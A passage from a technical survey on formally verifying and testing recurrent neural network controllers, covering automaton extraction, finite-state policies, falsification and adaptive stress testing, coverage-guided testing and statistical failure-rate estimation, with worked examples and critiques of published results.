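3. If it finds one, the program replays the sequence on the network. If the network accepts it too, the error is real and the program stops. If not, the machine is wrong, so L\* corrects it and the program returns to step 2.
4. If the model checker finds nothing, the program runs the network on random sequences. If the network accepts one that the machine rejects, L\* corrects the machine and the program returns to step 2. Otherwise the program reports that the network satisfies the property.

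The random test checks only for sequences that the network accepts and the machine rejects. The opposite disagreement is harmless, because a machine that accepts extra sequences over-approximates the network and can still be used to prove safety.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared this method with random testing alone and with extracting a complete machine before checking it. They trained 30 LSTMs on random automata with up to 30 states and checked 138 properties, with a ten-minute limit for each.

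| Method | Average seconds | Properties with an error found | Average length of counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 92 | 122 | 111 |
| Extract first, then check | 444 | 30 | 7 |
| Check while learning | 21 | 109 | 11 |

Random testing found the most errors, but its counterexamples were harder to learn from and ten times longer. Checking during learning was faster than the alternatives because a rough machine is often enough to reveal a mistake. Its final machines had 26 states on average, compared with 319 when extraction came first. Seven networks that recognise chains of contact between people, for tracing infections, had an average accuracy of 99% on test data. Machines with only two states led to a real error in each of these networks, in 0.4 seconds on average.

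A machine also shows how an error might repeat. In one case the network wrongly accepted the sequence a, b, c, e, e, and the first four symbols formed a loop in the machine. When the researchers repeated the loop up to 100 times, the network made the same mistake each time. They traced 81 of the 109 counterexamples to repeating errors of this kind.

Any counterexample this method returns is certain, but a verdict of "satisfied" is only statistical. With the settings in these experiments, the verdict means there is at least 99.95% confidence that fewer than one random sequence in 2,000 violates the property. In these random sequences, every symbol is equally likely at each step, and the sequence ends with a fixed probability after each symbol, so they do not resemble the observations in a real flight. Khmelnitsky and colleagues left closed loops to future work.

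### Giving the network a discrete memory

Koul and colleagues modify the network so that it has finitely many states. They start with an ordinary trained network, because they could not train a good discrete one for Atari games from scratch. They record its hidden states as it runs and use them to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input. Every entry in this code must be −1, 0 or 1. They insert the autoencoder between one time step and the next, so that only the code carries information forward. A second autoencoder encodes the observations in the same way. If the modified network plays worse, they train it further to match the original's action probabilities.

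*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) points out that the method works regardless of how the original network learned its task. The method also answers Kolen's objection better than a partition imposed from outside, because the codes are the modified network's only memory.

A code with 64 entries has 3^64, or about 10^30, possible values, but very few occur in play. Koul and colleagues tabulated the codes and transitions from many games and merged equivalent states. They repeated this with four combinations of code lengths. The table shows the best discrete score for each game and the range of machine sizes.

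| Game | Original score | Best discrete score | States recorded | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |

The small machines revealed how the controllers choose their moves, which is hard to see by watching the games. The Pong controller chooses each action from the current observation and makes no real use of its memory. The Bowling controller ignores the screen and plays a fixed sequence of moves.

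In Breakout, a player who clears the first board has to press the fire button to continue. The original network did this, but the discrete one waited until the game timed out. This situation was so rare in the recorded games that the autoencoders did not learn to reproduce it. The transition table also covers only what happened in those games, so it cannot support a proof about an observation that never occurred in a given state.

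### Policies for partly observed problems

*Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021) combines this kind of extraction with a check of the closed loop. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a plant model with finitely many states. Each action can lead to several next states, with known probabilities, and the controller sees only an observation, which may be the same for several states. The user states the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about sequences of events. An example requirement is "with probability at least 0.9, avoid the obstacles until reaching the target".

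The researchers train an LSTM and insert an autoencoder whose code has B entries, which limits the memory to at most 3^B values. They then simulate the network to build a finite-state controller, which resembles a Moore machine but can choose its actions at random. Fixing the controller leaves the plant no free choices, so the two together form a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with known probabilities. A model checker then computes the exact probability of meeting the requirement by solving linear equations.

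If the probability is too low, the program finds the critical combinations of memory value and plant state and measures how random the controller's choices are there. Nearly random choices suggest that the network has not learned which action to take, so it gets more training data that starts from those states. If the choices are consistent but wrong, the program increases B to allow more memory.

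In a small example, a robot starts in one of three places that look identical to it. A controller with one memory value that always moves up reaches the goal with probability one third. Because this controller's choices are not random, the program adds a second memory value. The robot can then alternate between up and down, which satisfies the requirement of reaching the goal with probability at least 0.9.

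In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) tested an earlier version of the method on robots in grid worlds. On the largest problem, with 160,000 states, a controller with nine memory values reached its target safely with probability 0.98, after a little over two hours of computation. A standard tool that computes controllers directly ran out of memory on a 625-state version of that problem. The paper describes the results as within 2% of the optimum, but its figures show costs about 9% and 10% above those of the best solver on two of the smaller problems. The 2021 version handles models with up to millions of states. Adding memory values improved its results up to a point, then made little difference.

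*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* objects that such discretisation grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state and therefore suits only small networks. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to cover the whole hidden space. The extraction, however, lists only the codes that occur in simulation, and none of the controllers in the 2020 experiments needed more than 16. It takes little computation because it leaves the rest of the hidden space unexamined.

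### Whether the proof covers the network

The model checker's result is exact for the extracted controller, but Carr and colleagues warn that it does not directly carry over to the network. It would carry over if both chose the same action, or the same action probabilities, after every history that can occur in the closed loop. Researchers usually estimate this agreement from samples, and even a high estimate can leave a substantial chance of disagreement during a run. If the machine and the network agree on 99.9% of steps and disagreements are independent, the chance that they never disagree over a 500-step flight is 0.999^500, or about 61%. After the first disagreement, the network may steer the plant into situations that the proof does not cover. Real disagreements are unlikely to be independent, and may cluster in rare situations like the cleared board in Breakout.

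Proving the agreement one cell at a time would be a stronger approach. For each cell and each range of observations, a verifier would have to show that every hidden state in the cell produces the machine's action and moves to the machine's next cell. Each query needs only one copy of the network, as in an invariant check. The machine could also list several possible actions or next states, as long as the network's behaviour is always among them. This is how the cells of the leaky network gave a sound proof. However, the cells would have to cover every feasible hidden state, and none of the extraction studies above attempts this.

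### Deploying the machine instead

An engineer can avoid having to show that the finite-state machine behaves like the network by installing the machine as the controller and using the network only to find it. The proof then applies to the controller that runs, although it still depends on the plant model. In four of the six Atari games, this would not have reduced performance. The best discrete version scored 21% less than the original in Space Invaders and 45% less in Breakout.

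The installed controller may still contain a neural network. In the Atari experiments, a trained encoder turns each screen into one of the machine's observations. A proof about the table of states does not show that the encoder will assign a new image to the right observation. Carr and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a finite set of observations from the start. For a drone, someone would have to divide 22 continuous readings into classes and show that the plant model is correct for every reading in each class.

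Recent work still seeks finite-state controllers as an end in themselves. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, does so both for ordinary POMDPs and for problems in which the controller doesn't know which of several plant models is the true one. Finding a controller that satisfies a temporal-logic requirement in a POMDP is undecidable in general (*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, 2023), so a search can fail even when a suitable controller exists.

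## Testing with input sequences

A tester only has to run the controller, so testing works on networks that are too large or too irregular for the proof methods above. The difficulty is choosing the test cases. A controller without memory can be tested on one observation at a time, but a test case for a controller with memory consists of a starting hidden state and a sequence of observations, because an observation that is harmless after one history may cause a failure after another.

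Input sequences that trigger a failure can be very rare. Suppose an output of 16 or more counts as a failure in the one-cell network of Jacoby and colleagues, which takes at least six steps to reach 16. If the inputs are whole numbers from −3 to 3, only 28 of the 117,649 six-step sequences cause a failure, or about one in 4,200. If failures began at 31 instead, the shortest would take 11 steps, and only about one in 25 million sequences of that length would cause one. Testing every possible first input would reveal neither failure, because the first output is never above 3.

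### Recording every step

A good test log has one row per time step, containing the observation, the hidden state, the action and the plant's state. The tester checks the requirement on every row. The first example run of the one-cell network gave the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. If outputs above 1.5 were forbidden, a tester who checked only the final output would miss the violation at step 2.

The recorded hidden states also help explain why two runs diverged from the same position. A tester can load a recorded hidden state and the matching plant state back into the simulator and try many continuations from the middle of a run. Because an actual run produced that combination, any failure found this way is one the simulated system can reach from its normal start.

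### How close a run came to failing

A verdict of "pass" says nothing about whether the run almost failed, so it can't guide a search. Falsification replaces the verdict with a number and looks for inputs that make the number as low as possible. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe the language that testers commonly use for this, signal temporal logic. It builds requirements from comparisons, such as "the position is at least −1.4", and from words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", each with a time interval. Every requirement has a robustness value, which is positive if a run satisfies it and negative if the run violates it:

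- A comparison such as p ≥ c has the value p − c.
- "Always" takes the lowest value over the interval, and "eventually" takes the highest.
- "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" changes the sign.

The cart from the Lyapunov example, whose controller steers by a remembered distance h, can serve as a test case. Suppose the wind can also push the cart by up to half a metre in either direction at each step:

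p_t = p_{t-1} − 0.5·h_{t-1} + w_t

h_t = p_{t-1}

The cart starts on the marker with an empty memory, and there is a wall 1.4 metres to the left. p must stay at or above −1.4 during the first six steps, so the robustness value is the lowest value of p + 1.4 over those steps. The table shows four runs, where L and R are full gusts to the left and right.

| Gusts | Positions after steps 1 to 6 | Robustness |
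|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.4 |
| L L L L L L | −0.5, −1, −1.25, −1.25, −1.125, −1 | 0.15 |
| R L L L L L | 0.5, 0, −0.75, −1.25, −1.375, −1.25 | 0.025 |
| R R L L L L | 0.5, 1, 0.25, −0.75, −1.375, −1.5 | −0.1 |

The obvious test, a steady wind to the left, never pushes the cart further than 1.25 metres. Two gusts to the right come closer to causing a crash because the controller stores those positions and is still steering left when the wind turns. Only two of the 64 sequences of full gusts drive the cart into the wall. A program can search for them by reversing one gust at a time and keeping any change that lowers the robustness value. Starting from the second row, it finds one in two changes. With only a pass or fail result, the program could not have ranked the third row above the second.

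The same program can also get stuck. If it starts with six gusts to the right, it reverses the first three and reaches L L L R R R, with a value of 0.15. No single reversal lowers that value, so the search stops without finding a failure.

Practical tools use less greedy searches. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reviews earlier work and mentions simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse run to escape such dead ends. Other tools grow a tree of simulated runs towards randomly chosen states. These tools need to measure the distance between two states, which is hard to define when the state mixes variables of different types and scales. They also have to set the simulator's state directly, which is impossible if part of it is hidden.

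### The most likely failure

Some failures are always possible. An oncoming car can swerve into another driver's lane at the last moment, and no controller can prevent every such collision. Lee and colleagues therefore search for the failure that is most likely to happen. Their method, adaptive stress testing, needs a probability model of the disturbances, such as wind or other vehicles. If x_t is the disturbance at step t and s_t is the state of the whole simulation, the aim is to maximise

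p(x_0 | s_0) · p(x_1 | s_1) · … · p(x_n | s_n)

over all sequences of disturbances that end in a failure. In the cart example, the third gust has no effect on the position at step six. If calm air is more likely than a gust, the best sequence leaves the third step calm.

The program treats this as a game in which it chooses the disturbances and receives a reward. At each step, the reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, because adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. At the end, the program receives a bonus if the system failed. Otherwise it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft. If the gap between bonus and penalty is large enough, the program first looks for a failure and then for a more likely one.

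The method can test a system whose memory the tester cannot read. The program controls disturbances indirectly by choosing seeds, numbers that determine what the simulator's random number generator produces. The same seeds always give the same run, so the program can return to any earlier point by restarting the simulation and replaying the seeds up to that point. It explores the possible seed sequences with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries promising branches more often but still visits the others.

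Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The researchers received it as a closed program that keeps a hidden state between calls, so although ACAS X is not a recurrent network, they faced the same problem as someone testing a recurrent controller from outside. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew. The pilots obeyed the system's first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. A failure was a near mid-air collision, with two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

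The researchers took 100 starting positions for two aircraft from a statistical model of US air traffic and ran 2,000 search iterations for each. The search found near-collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found none. With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. These are not accident rates, because the starting positions were likely to lead to a conflict and the search looked for the worst possible flying from there.

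In one two-aircraft case, the planes crossed in altitude during the pilots' reaction time, so the one told to climb started its climb from below the other. The failure depended on the timing of events over 36 seconds. In some three-aircraft cases, the system told all three to follow the same climb rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. This problem arises because the aircraft coordinate in pairs. The developers already knew about it and were working on it.

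The accuracy of the likelihoods depends on the probability model. Some of the near-collisions involved a pilot suddenly manoeuvring towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues consider these even less likely than their model implies, because real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert that was not simulated.

The same approach can compare two systems by running them side by side and searching for cases in which only one fails. Across 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 paths, from 10 of those positions, on which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. A second search found 39 paths, from 22 starting positions, on which only TCAS failed. An engineer could also use this kind of comparison to find what a retrained controller does worse than the old version.

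Later work has mostly improved the search. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. This method found failures that were more likely to occur, and did so more efficiently. Manganaris and colleagues (2026) still describe falsification as effective for finding bugs but a weaker form of validation than proof.

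### Good averages and persistent failures

Testers can also search for runs that go wrong and never recover. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, searched for such runs in two standard tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. None of their controllers had memory. They compared deep networks with small networks and short formulas, which engineers often prefer because they are easier to understand.

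They first made a small change to how the simulator updates position and velocity at each time step. The pendulum's training simulator updates the velocity first and uses the new value to update the position, while the alternative rule uses the old velocity. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for the starting states with the worst total score over 1,000 steps. The table gives the pendulum results, where zero is a perfect score and worse scores are more negative.

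| Controller | Average over 100 runs, training simulator | Average, other update rule | Worst run found, training simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | −150 | −703 | −874 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | −157 | −304 | −927 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −426 |

The averages cover runs of 200 steps and the worst runs last 1,000, but the extra length alone doesn't explain the difference, because a pendulum balancing upright loses almost nothing per step. On the training simulator, the three controllers have nearly the same average. With the other update rule, the formula often leaves the pendulum swinging back and forth.

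Cyranka and colleagues proved that some of these bad runs last forever. They looked for a periodic orbit, a run that returns exactly to an earlier state and therefore repeats. A computer program checked that a true orbit exists close to the computed one, using intervals that account for every rounding error. One of their own formulas has such an orbit in the training simulator, even though it scored −207 on average there. The researchers report that these orbits are stable, so runs that start nearby stay nearby.

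Some of the extreme scores look less alarming on inspection. One formula's worst run scored −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, or −π² per step. This is exactly the score for a pendulum hanging motionless, so a small push might be enough to get it out of that state.

On the pendulum, the search found no stable orbit of this kind for the deep network. The deep network was also the most reliable controller on the cart task, but it still had very bad runs when the researchers halved the time step. These results are evidence against the assumption that simpler controllers are safer, which matters for anyone planning to replace a network with a small formula or state machine. However, the evidence comes from only two tasks, and a simple controller is easier to check for such orbits. For the deep network on the cart task, the intervals grew too wide for the researchers to prove how bad the worst runs were.

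A recurrent controller could have the same kind of persistent failure, with its hidden state as part of the loop. The search would then have to vary the controller's initial hidden state as well as the plant's state. Hidden states logged during real runs would be sensible starting points.

### Counting visited hidden states

Programmers judge a set of tests for ordinary software partly by its coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. A neural network runs the same code on every input, so researchers measure its internal activity instead. The simplest measure, neuron coverage, is the share of units whose value exceeds a threshold in at least one test. *RNN-Test* (2019) found neuron coverage nearly useless for a recurrent network. At most four inputs were enough to reach 100%, and testing guided by neuron coverage found no adversarial inputs, which are slightly altered inputs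 that cause a mistake.

Du, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *DeepStellar*, count hidden states. Their tool works in four steps.

1. It runs the network on its training data and records the hidden state at every step.
2. It finds the few directions in which these states vary most and ignores the rest.
3. It divides each direction into equal intervals, which gives a grid of cells.
4. It counts how often the network moves from each cell to each other cell. The result is a Markov chain, which the tool uses only to measure tests and not to prove anything.

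State coverage is the share of the cells visited in training that the tests also visit. Transition coverage is the share of the moves between cells made in training that the tests also make. Three other measures either weight cells and moves by how common or rare they are, or count cells just outside the region the training data reached.

The tool generates tests by altering an image, for instance by rotating it or adding noise, and runs the network on the result. If the network misclassifies the image, the tool records a fault. If the network classifies it correctly but the run reached a new cell or made a new move, the tool keeps the image and alters it further. Du and colleagues tested two networks that read handwritten digits, an LSTM and a GRU, each with 128 hidden numbers. They ran each method for six hours, starting from 100 images, and averaged the results over five repetitions.

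| Guided by | LSTM: states covered | LSTM: transitions covered | LSTM: faults | GRU: transitions covered | GRU: faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State coverage | 98% | 53% | 87,596 | 43% | 69,777 |
| Transition coverage | 98% | 96% | 41,614 | 94% | 35,228 |
| Nothing (random) | 86% | 74% | 2,219 | 72% | 19,738 |
| Neuron coverage, unrolled network | 65% | 26% | 300 | 21% | 244 |

Testing guided by hidden states clearly found more faults than random testing, but how many more is uncertain. The paper's abstract gives a ratio of about three, which fits the GRU results. The ratio for the LSTM is 39, so the figure of 2,219 may be a misprint. Many of the faults must also be variations on the same mistake, since the nearly 90,000 misclassified images came from only 100 originals.

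The table also shows that high coverage is a poor sign of good tests. Random testing covered far more transitions than the state-guided method but found far fewer faults. On the LSTM, the two guided methods covered the same share of states, yet one found twice as many faults as the other. Coverage seems more useful for deciding which inputs to keep altering than when to stop testing.

The score also depends on the grid. For a speech-recognition network, the same 100 recordings covered 67.9%, 13.7% or 1.7% of the states, depending on how finely Du and colleagues divided the hidden space. A requirement such as "tests must reach 90% state coverage" means little unless it also specifies the grid.

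The better evidence for coverage comes from the tool's forerunner, *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018). Du, Xie and colleagues took 100 recordings that a speech-recognition network transcribed perfectly and made 10,000 altered versions by changing the volume, speed or background noise. The versions with more transcription errors tended to share fewer hidden states with the original. This suggests that reaching new states helps to find errors. But a stronger alteration probably changes the hidden states and also makes the speech harder to recognise, so the new states may not cause the errors.

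*testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) bases its measures on the known structure of an LSTM instead of a grid. One measure counts the time steps at which some test makes the hidden state change by more than a threshold. Another counts the steps at which the forget gate, which controls how much old memory the network keeps, has a high average value. A third counts the different patterns of rising and falling in the hidden values over several steps. In the paper's example, the tool generated 2,000 tests for a digit-reading network that takes in one row of an image at a time. The number of faults depends on how large an alteration still counts as harmless, so the paper plots it against that limit instead of giving one total.

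The longer paper, *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), refines these measures. Its pattern measure splits a run into five segments and labels each as low, medium or high, which gives 3^5 = 243 patterns to cover. Tests that started from images of a single digit could not reach high coverage, even with thousands of alterations. Starting from several digits worked better, so the measures reflect how varied the tests are. The tool also found backdoor inputs, which contain a trigger that someone planted during training to force a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues argue that coverage doesn't have to correlate strongly with any one type of fault, as long as the tests are varied and realistic.

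The two papers differ on whether a test generator should try to raise the coverage score. The first follows 1990s advice for ordinary software and avoids this, because a generator can raise the score without testing anything important. The second uses a genetic algorithm to search for inputs that meet conditions no test has yet met. This reaches rare behaviour faster, but it makes the final score weaker evidence that the tests are thorough.

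Newer work continues to address these weaknesses. *DeepCover* (2024) extracts a state machine from a recurrent network and uses it to measure coverage and to predict errors while the network is running. For deep networks in general, Li Huang, Weifeng Sun and colleagues observe in *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing* that a few inputs can achieve full coverage on some measures, after which adding more tests doesn't consistently improve the model.

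Most of these experiments concern classifiers and speech recognition. For a controller, a tester would check whether the requirement holds at every step, rather than whether the answer changed. The grid should also include the plant's state, because a hidden state that is safe at high altitude may be dangerous near the ground.

### When a search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, adaptive stress testing returned a path without a near-collision. Lee and colleagues point out that, in each case, either no near-collision was reachable from the starting point or the search missed it. The cart example shows how easily a search can miss a failure, since one that began with the wrong gusts stopped at 0.15 although a crash was only a few changes away. Running a search for longer makes a miss less likely but can't rule one out without a proof that the search has covered every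 case.

Huang and colleagues distinguish between debug testing, which tries to provoke as many failures as possible, and operational testing, which imitates normal use to build confidence in the system. Guided searches are debug testing. Even a million guided runs without a failure don't show how often the system fails in normal use, because the program chose them for being unusual. Estimating that rate requires runs drawn at random from realistic conditions.

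When a search finds no faults, that result is more informative if the tester knows which faults the search can find. One way to learn this is mutation testing. The tester deliberately damages copies of the network and counts how many the tests expose. If the search misses most of these planted faults, its failure to find a real one is only weak evidence that none exists. For a controller with memory, some planted faults should appear only after a long history, such as an error that begins once a value in its memory has stayed high for 200 steps. A search limited to 50-step runs that start with an empty memory cannot find that fault.

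## Estimating how often failures occur

In statistical verification, an engineer estimates how often a controller fails by running the closed loop many times under randomly drawn conditions and counting the failures. The calculation uses only the number of runs and failures, so it works equally well whether the hidden state has 16 numbers or 16 million. The method can show that failures are probably rare, but not that they are impossible.

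### Counting failures in random runs

Suppose an engineer draws the starting point, wind and sensor noise of each run from fixed distributions, and the controller fails in an unknown fraction p of all such runs. After n independent runs, the observed share of failures, p̂, is probably close to p. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the chance of a large error:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

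To keep that chance below δ, the engineer needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence means ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, which gives 18,445 runs. Making the estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many runs, about 1.8 million.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every value of p, so its bound is loose when the controller rarely fails. If no run fails, a simpler argument gives a much tighter bound. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is 0.999^3000, or just under 5%. So 3,000 failure-free runs show with 95% confidence that the controller fails in at most 0.1% of runs. Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of 2.5% from the same runs. In general, n failure-free runs give a 95% confidence bound of about 3/n.

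The 95% confidence applies to the test, not to any particular controller that passes it. If every controller a company tests fails in 0.11% of runs, about 4% of them will still pass, and all of those will have a failure rate above the bound.

If each run is a five-second flight, a bound of 0.1% still allows one failure in every 83 minutes of flying. The bound also requires the runs to be independent. Steps within a run are not independent, because each depends on the one before, so six flights of 500 steps each provide only six independent samples, not 3,000. If all six flights succeed, the engineer can conclude only that the failure rate per flight is below 39%.

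### When failures are rare

Showing that a controller fails in at most one flight in a million takes about three million flights without a failure. Measuring such a rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 failures, and therefore 100 million flights.

The cart that steers by a remembered distance shows how much a better choice of samples can help. In the version with wind, it hits the wall within six steps only if full gusts push it right at steps 1 and 2 and left at steps 4, 5 and 6; the wind at step 3 makes no difference. Suppose that at each step the air has an 80% chance of being calm and a 10% chance of a full gust in each direction. The cart then crashes in one run in 100,000 (0.1^5), and a test of 3,000 random runs has a 97% chance of finding no crash.

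Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. Suppose the engineer raises the chance of a gust in each direction to 40% at every step except the third. Each of the five gusts needed for a crash is then four times as common as in reality, so crashes are 4^5 = 1,024 times as common, and the engineer counts each one as 1/1,024 of a crash. About 102 of 10,000 runs will crash, which gives an estimate very close to one in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about ten million runs to produce as many crashes.

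This engineer knows what causes a crash, but another might wrongly believe that only gusts to the left are dangerous, and so raise their chance to 80% and cut the chance of gusts to the right to 1%. Then 10,000 runs would have a 60% chance of containing no crash, in which case the estimated crash rate would be zero. A directed search, such as the one Lee and colleagues used on aircraft, can help identify which conditions to make more common.

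Splitting leaves the odds unchanged and copies the runs that are more likely to crash. About 100 of 10,000 ordinary runs begin with two gusts to the right. The engineer saves the cart's position and memory after step 2 of each of these runs, then continues each run 100 times with fresh random wind. About ten of the 10,000 continuations crash, so the estimate is 1/100 × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000 again.

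With a recurrent controller, the engineer has to copy the hidden state as well as the plant's state. The memory also makes it harder to decide which runs to copy. Copying the runs that come closest to the wall would discard the dangerous ones here, because after step 2 they are further from the wall than any others. They are dangerous because of what the controller has stored.

### Sampling hidden states instead of runs

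Whole runs give little information about situations they seldom reach. An engineer may want to know how a controller would act in one particular situation, given the different things it might remember on arriving there. RNN-ProVe, which Luca Marzari and Enrico Marchesini introduced in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimates what share of the feasible hidden states would make the controller take a forbidden action in that situation.

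Marzari and Marchesini prove that computing this share exactly is #P-hard. The class #P contains counting problems, such as how many combinations of true and false values satisfy a logical formula, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as all of them. The proof needs only a single time step with a fixed observation, so the hidden state is the network's only input. It then uses an earlier result that converts a formula into a network so that measuring a region of inputs is equivalent to counting the formula's solutions. For example, "a or b or c" is true for seven of its eight combinations. If each satisfying combination adds a region of the same size, dividing the total size by the size of one region gives seven.

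Sampling avoids this difficulty by allowing some error, but the estimate can miss rare cases. If a formula with 30 variables has exactly one solution, only about one in a billion assignments satisfies it. An estimate of zero is then accurate to within any practical margin, but it doesn't show whether a solution exists.

RNN-ProVe works in three steps.

1. While the controller trains, the program records which hidden states occur in each position.
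2. It uses these records to train a classifier, a second network that predicts whether a given hidden state is feasible in a given position.
3. For the position under study, it draws candidates uniformly from the whole range of hidden states and discards those the classifier rejects. It runs the controller for one step on each of the rest and reports the share that lead to the forbidden action.

In the main experiments, an agent had to cross a grid with obstacles in about 20% of the cells. It could see only adjacent cells, and its controller was a gated recurrent unit. The researchers compared RNN-ProVe with uniform sampling without the classifier, and with a slow baseline that applies the linear bounds of Ko and colleagues. The table shows the average share of hidden states that led to a violation. Each sampling method used a million candidates.

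| Grid | Hidden numbers | Uniform sampling | RNN-ProVe | Baseline | Baseline time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.44% | 223 seconds |
| 8×8 | 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% | 13.01% | 1,051 seconds |
| 16×16 | 12 | 4.94% | 0.79% | no result | over 45 minutes |

Uniform sampling overestimated violations by a factor of 17 on the smallest grid, because most of the hidden states it tried can't occur. Once the classifier was ready, RNN-ProVe took less than 0.03 seconds per grid. The 4×4 result is the strongest evidence for the method, because the baseline could use an exact test of which hidden states are feasible. On the 8×8 grid, the baseline relied on the same classifier as RNN-ProVe, so the agreement between them supports the sampling but not the classifier.

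In a second task, two agents had to push a box together. RNN-ProVe reported violation rates of 1.18% with 16 hidden numbers per agent and 1.73% with 32. These figures are for the worse of the two agents, so the chance that at least one of them makes a mistake could be up to twice as high.

### Testing the guarantee

Marzari and Marchesini give each estimate a margin of error. The margin is the sum of the classifier's error rate on held-out data, the uncertainty in that rate, and the uncertainty from sampling hidden states. On the 16×16 grid, at 99% confidence, the classifier's error rate contributes 1.64% and the two uncertainties just under 0.5% each, for a total of 2.61%. Since the estimate is 0.79%, the true rate could be anything from 0 to 3.4%, so even if the margin is right, the result doesn't show whether violations occur at all.

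The margin is probably too small, because the classifier's error rate covers all candidates while the estimate covers only the accepted ones. On the 16×16 grid, the classifier accepted 127,015 of a million candidates, or about 13%, and an error rate of 1.64% would mean 16,400 wrong decisions. If all of these were infeasible states that the classifier accepted, they would make up 13% of the accepted states. If they were all feasible states that it rejected, and each led to a violation, the true violation rate would be about 12%, not the estimated 0.79%.

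A safe margin therefore requires dividing both the classifier's error and the uncertainty in that error by the share of states accepted. The last column of the table shows the results, assuming that the held-out data contained as many cases as there were accepted states. This assumption reproduces the published margins.

| Grid | Classifier error | Candidates accepted | Published margin | Margin after dividing |
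|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0.03% | 12.7% | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| 8×8 | 0.01% | 11.0% | 1.05% | 5.3% |
| 16×16 | 1.64% | 12.7% | 2.61% | 17% |

These are worst cases, and on the 4×4 grid the real error was evidently much smaller. But they hold only if the classifier is as accurate on random candidates as on the held-out data, which may contain a different mix of states.

The theorem behind the margin also defines the true rate as the share of the whole hidden range that is both feasible and unsafe, whereas the experiments report the unsafe share of the accepted states. On the 8×8 grid, 13.37% of the accepted states were unsafe, but those unsafe states make up only about 1.5% of the whole range. The difference of almost 12 percentage points is far larger than the margin of 1.05%. The guarantee makes sense only if the true rate means the unsafe share of the feasible states, and under that definition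 the classifier's error needs to be divided.

The paper's worked example contains a smaller mistake. With a sampling error of 0.02 and δ = 0.0005, the theorem requires ln(4000)/0.0008, or about 10,368 accepted states. The paper prints ln(2000) and a result of 10,362, although ln(2000)/0.0008 is about 9,501. Being six samples short makes no practical difference, but the example also doesn't count rejected candidates. If the classifier accepts 13% of candidates, the program has to draw about 80,000 to get enough accepted states.

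Even with a correct margin, RNN-ProVe's percentage does not show how often the controller will fail in use, because it gives equal weight to equal volumes of hidden states, however often the controller visits them. Suppose that 13% of the feasible volume is unsafe, and that nine in ten visits to a position leave the hidden state in one particular tenth of the feasible volume, with visits spread evenly inside and outside that tenth. The controller then fails on about 1.4% of visits if the unsafe part lies entirely outside that tenth, and on about 90% if the unsafe part includes all of it.

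The feasible states in these grids have zero volume in the hidden space, because finitely many observations and actions allow only finitely many histories of each length, and each history leads to a single point. A uniform sample would practically never hit a feasible state. Since the classifier accepted more than a tenth of the candidates, it must accept whole regions around the recorded points, and the estimate depends on the size of those regions.

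The recorded points come from training, and Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that the guarantee depends on how well training covers the feasible histories. A new kind of sensor fault could produce hidden states that never occurred in training, and the classifier might label them infeasible. Training also keeps changing the network's weights, so the finished controller may not be able to produce some of the hidden states recorded early on.

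An engineer can avoid the classifier by running the finished controller under realistic conditions and recording its hidden state whenever it reaches the position. Hidden states then appear in the sample in proportion to how often they occur under those conditions. But if only one run in a thousand reaches the position, collecting 3,000 independent visits takes about three million runs.

### Training until the controller passes

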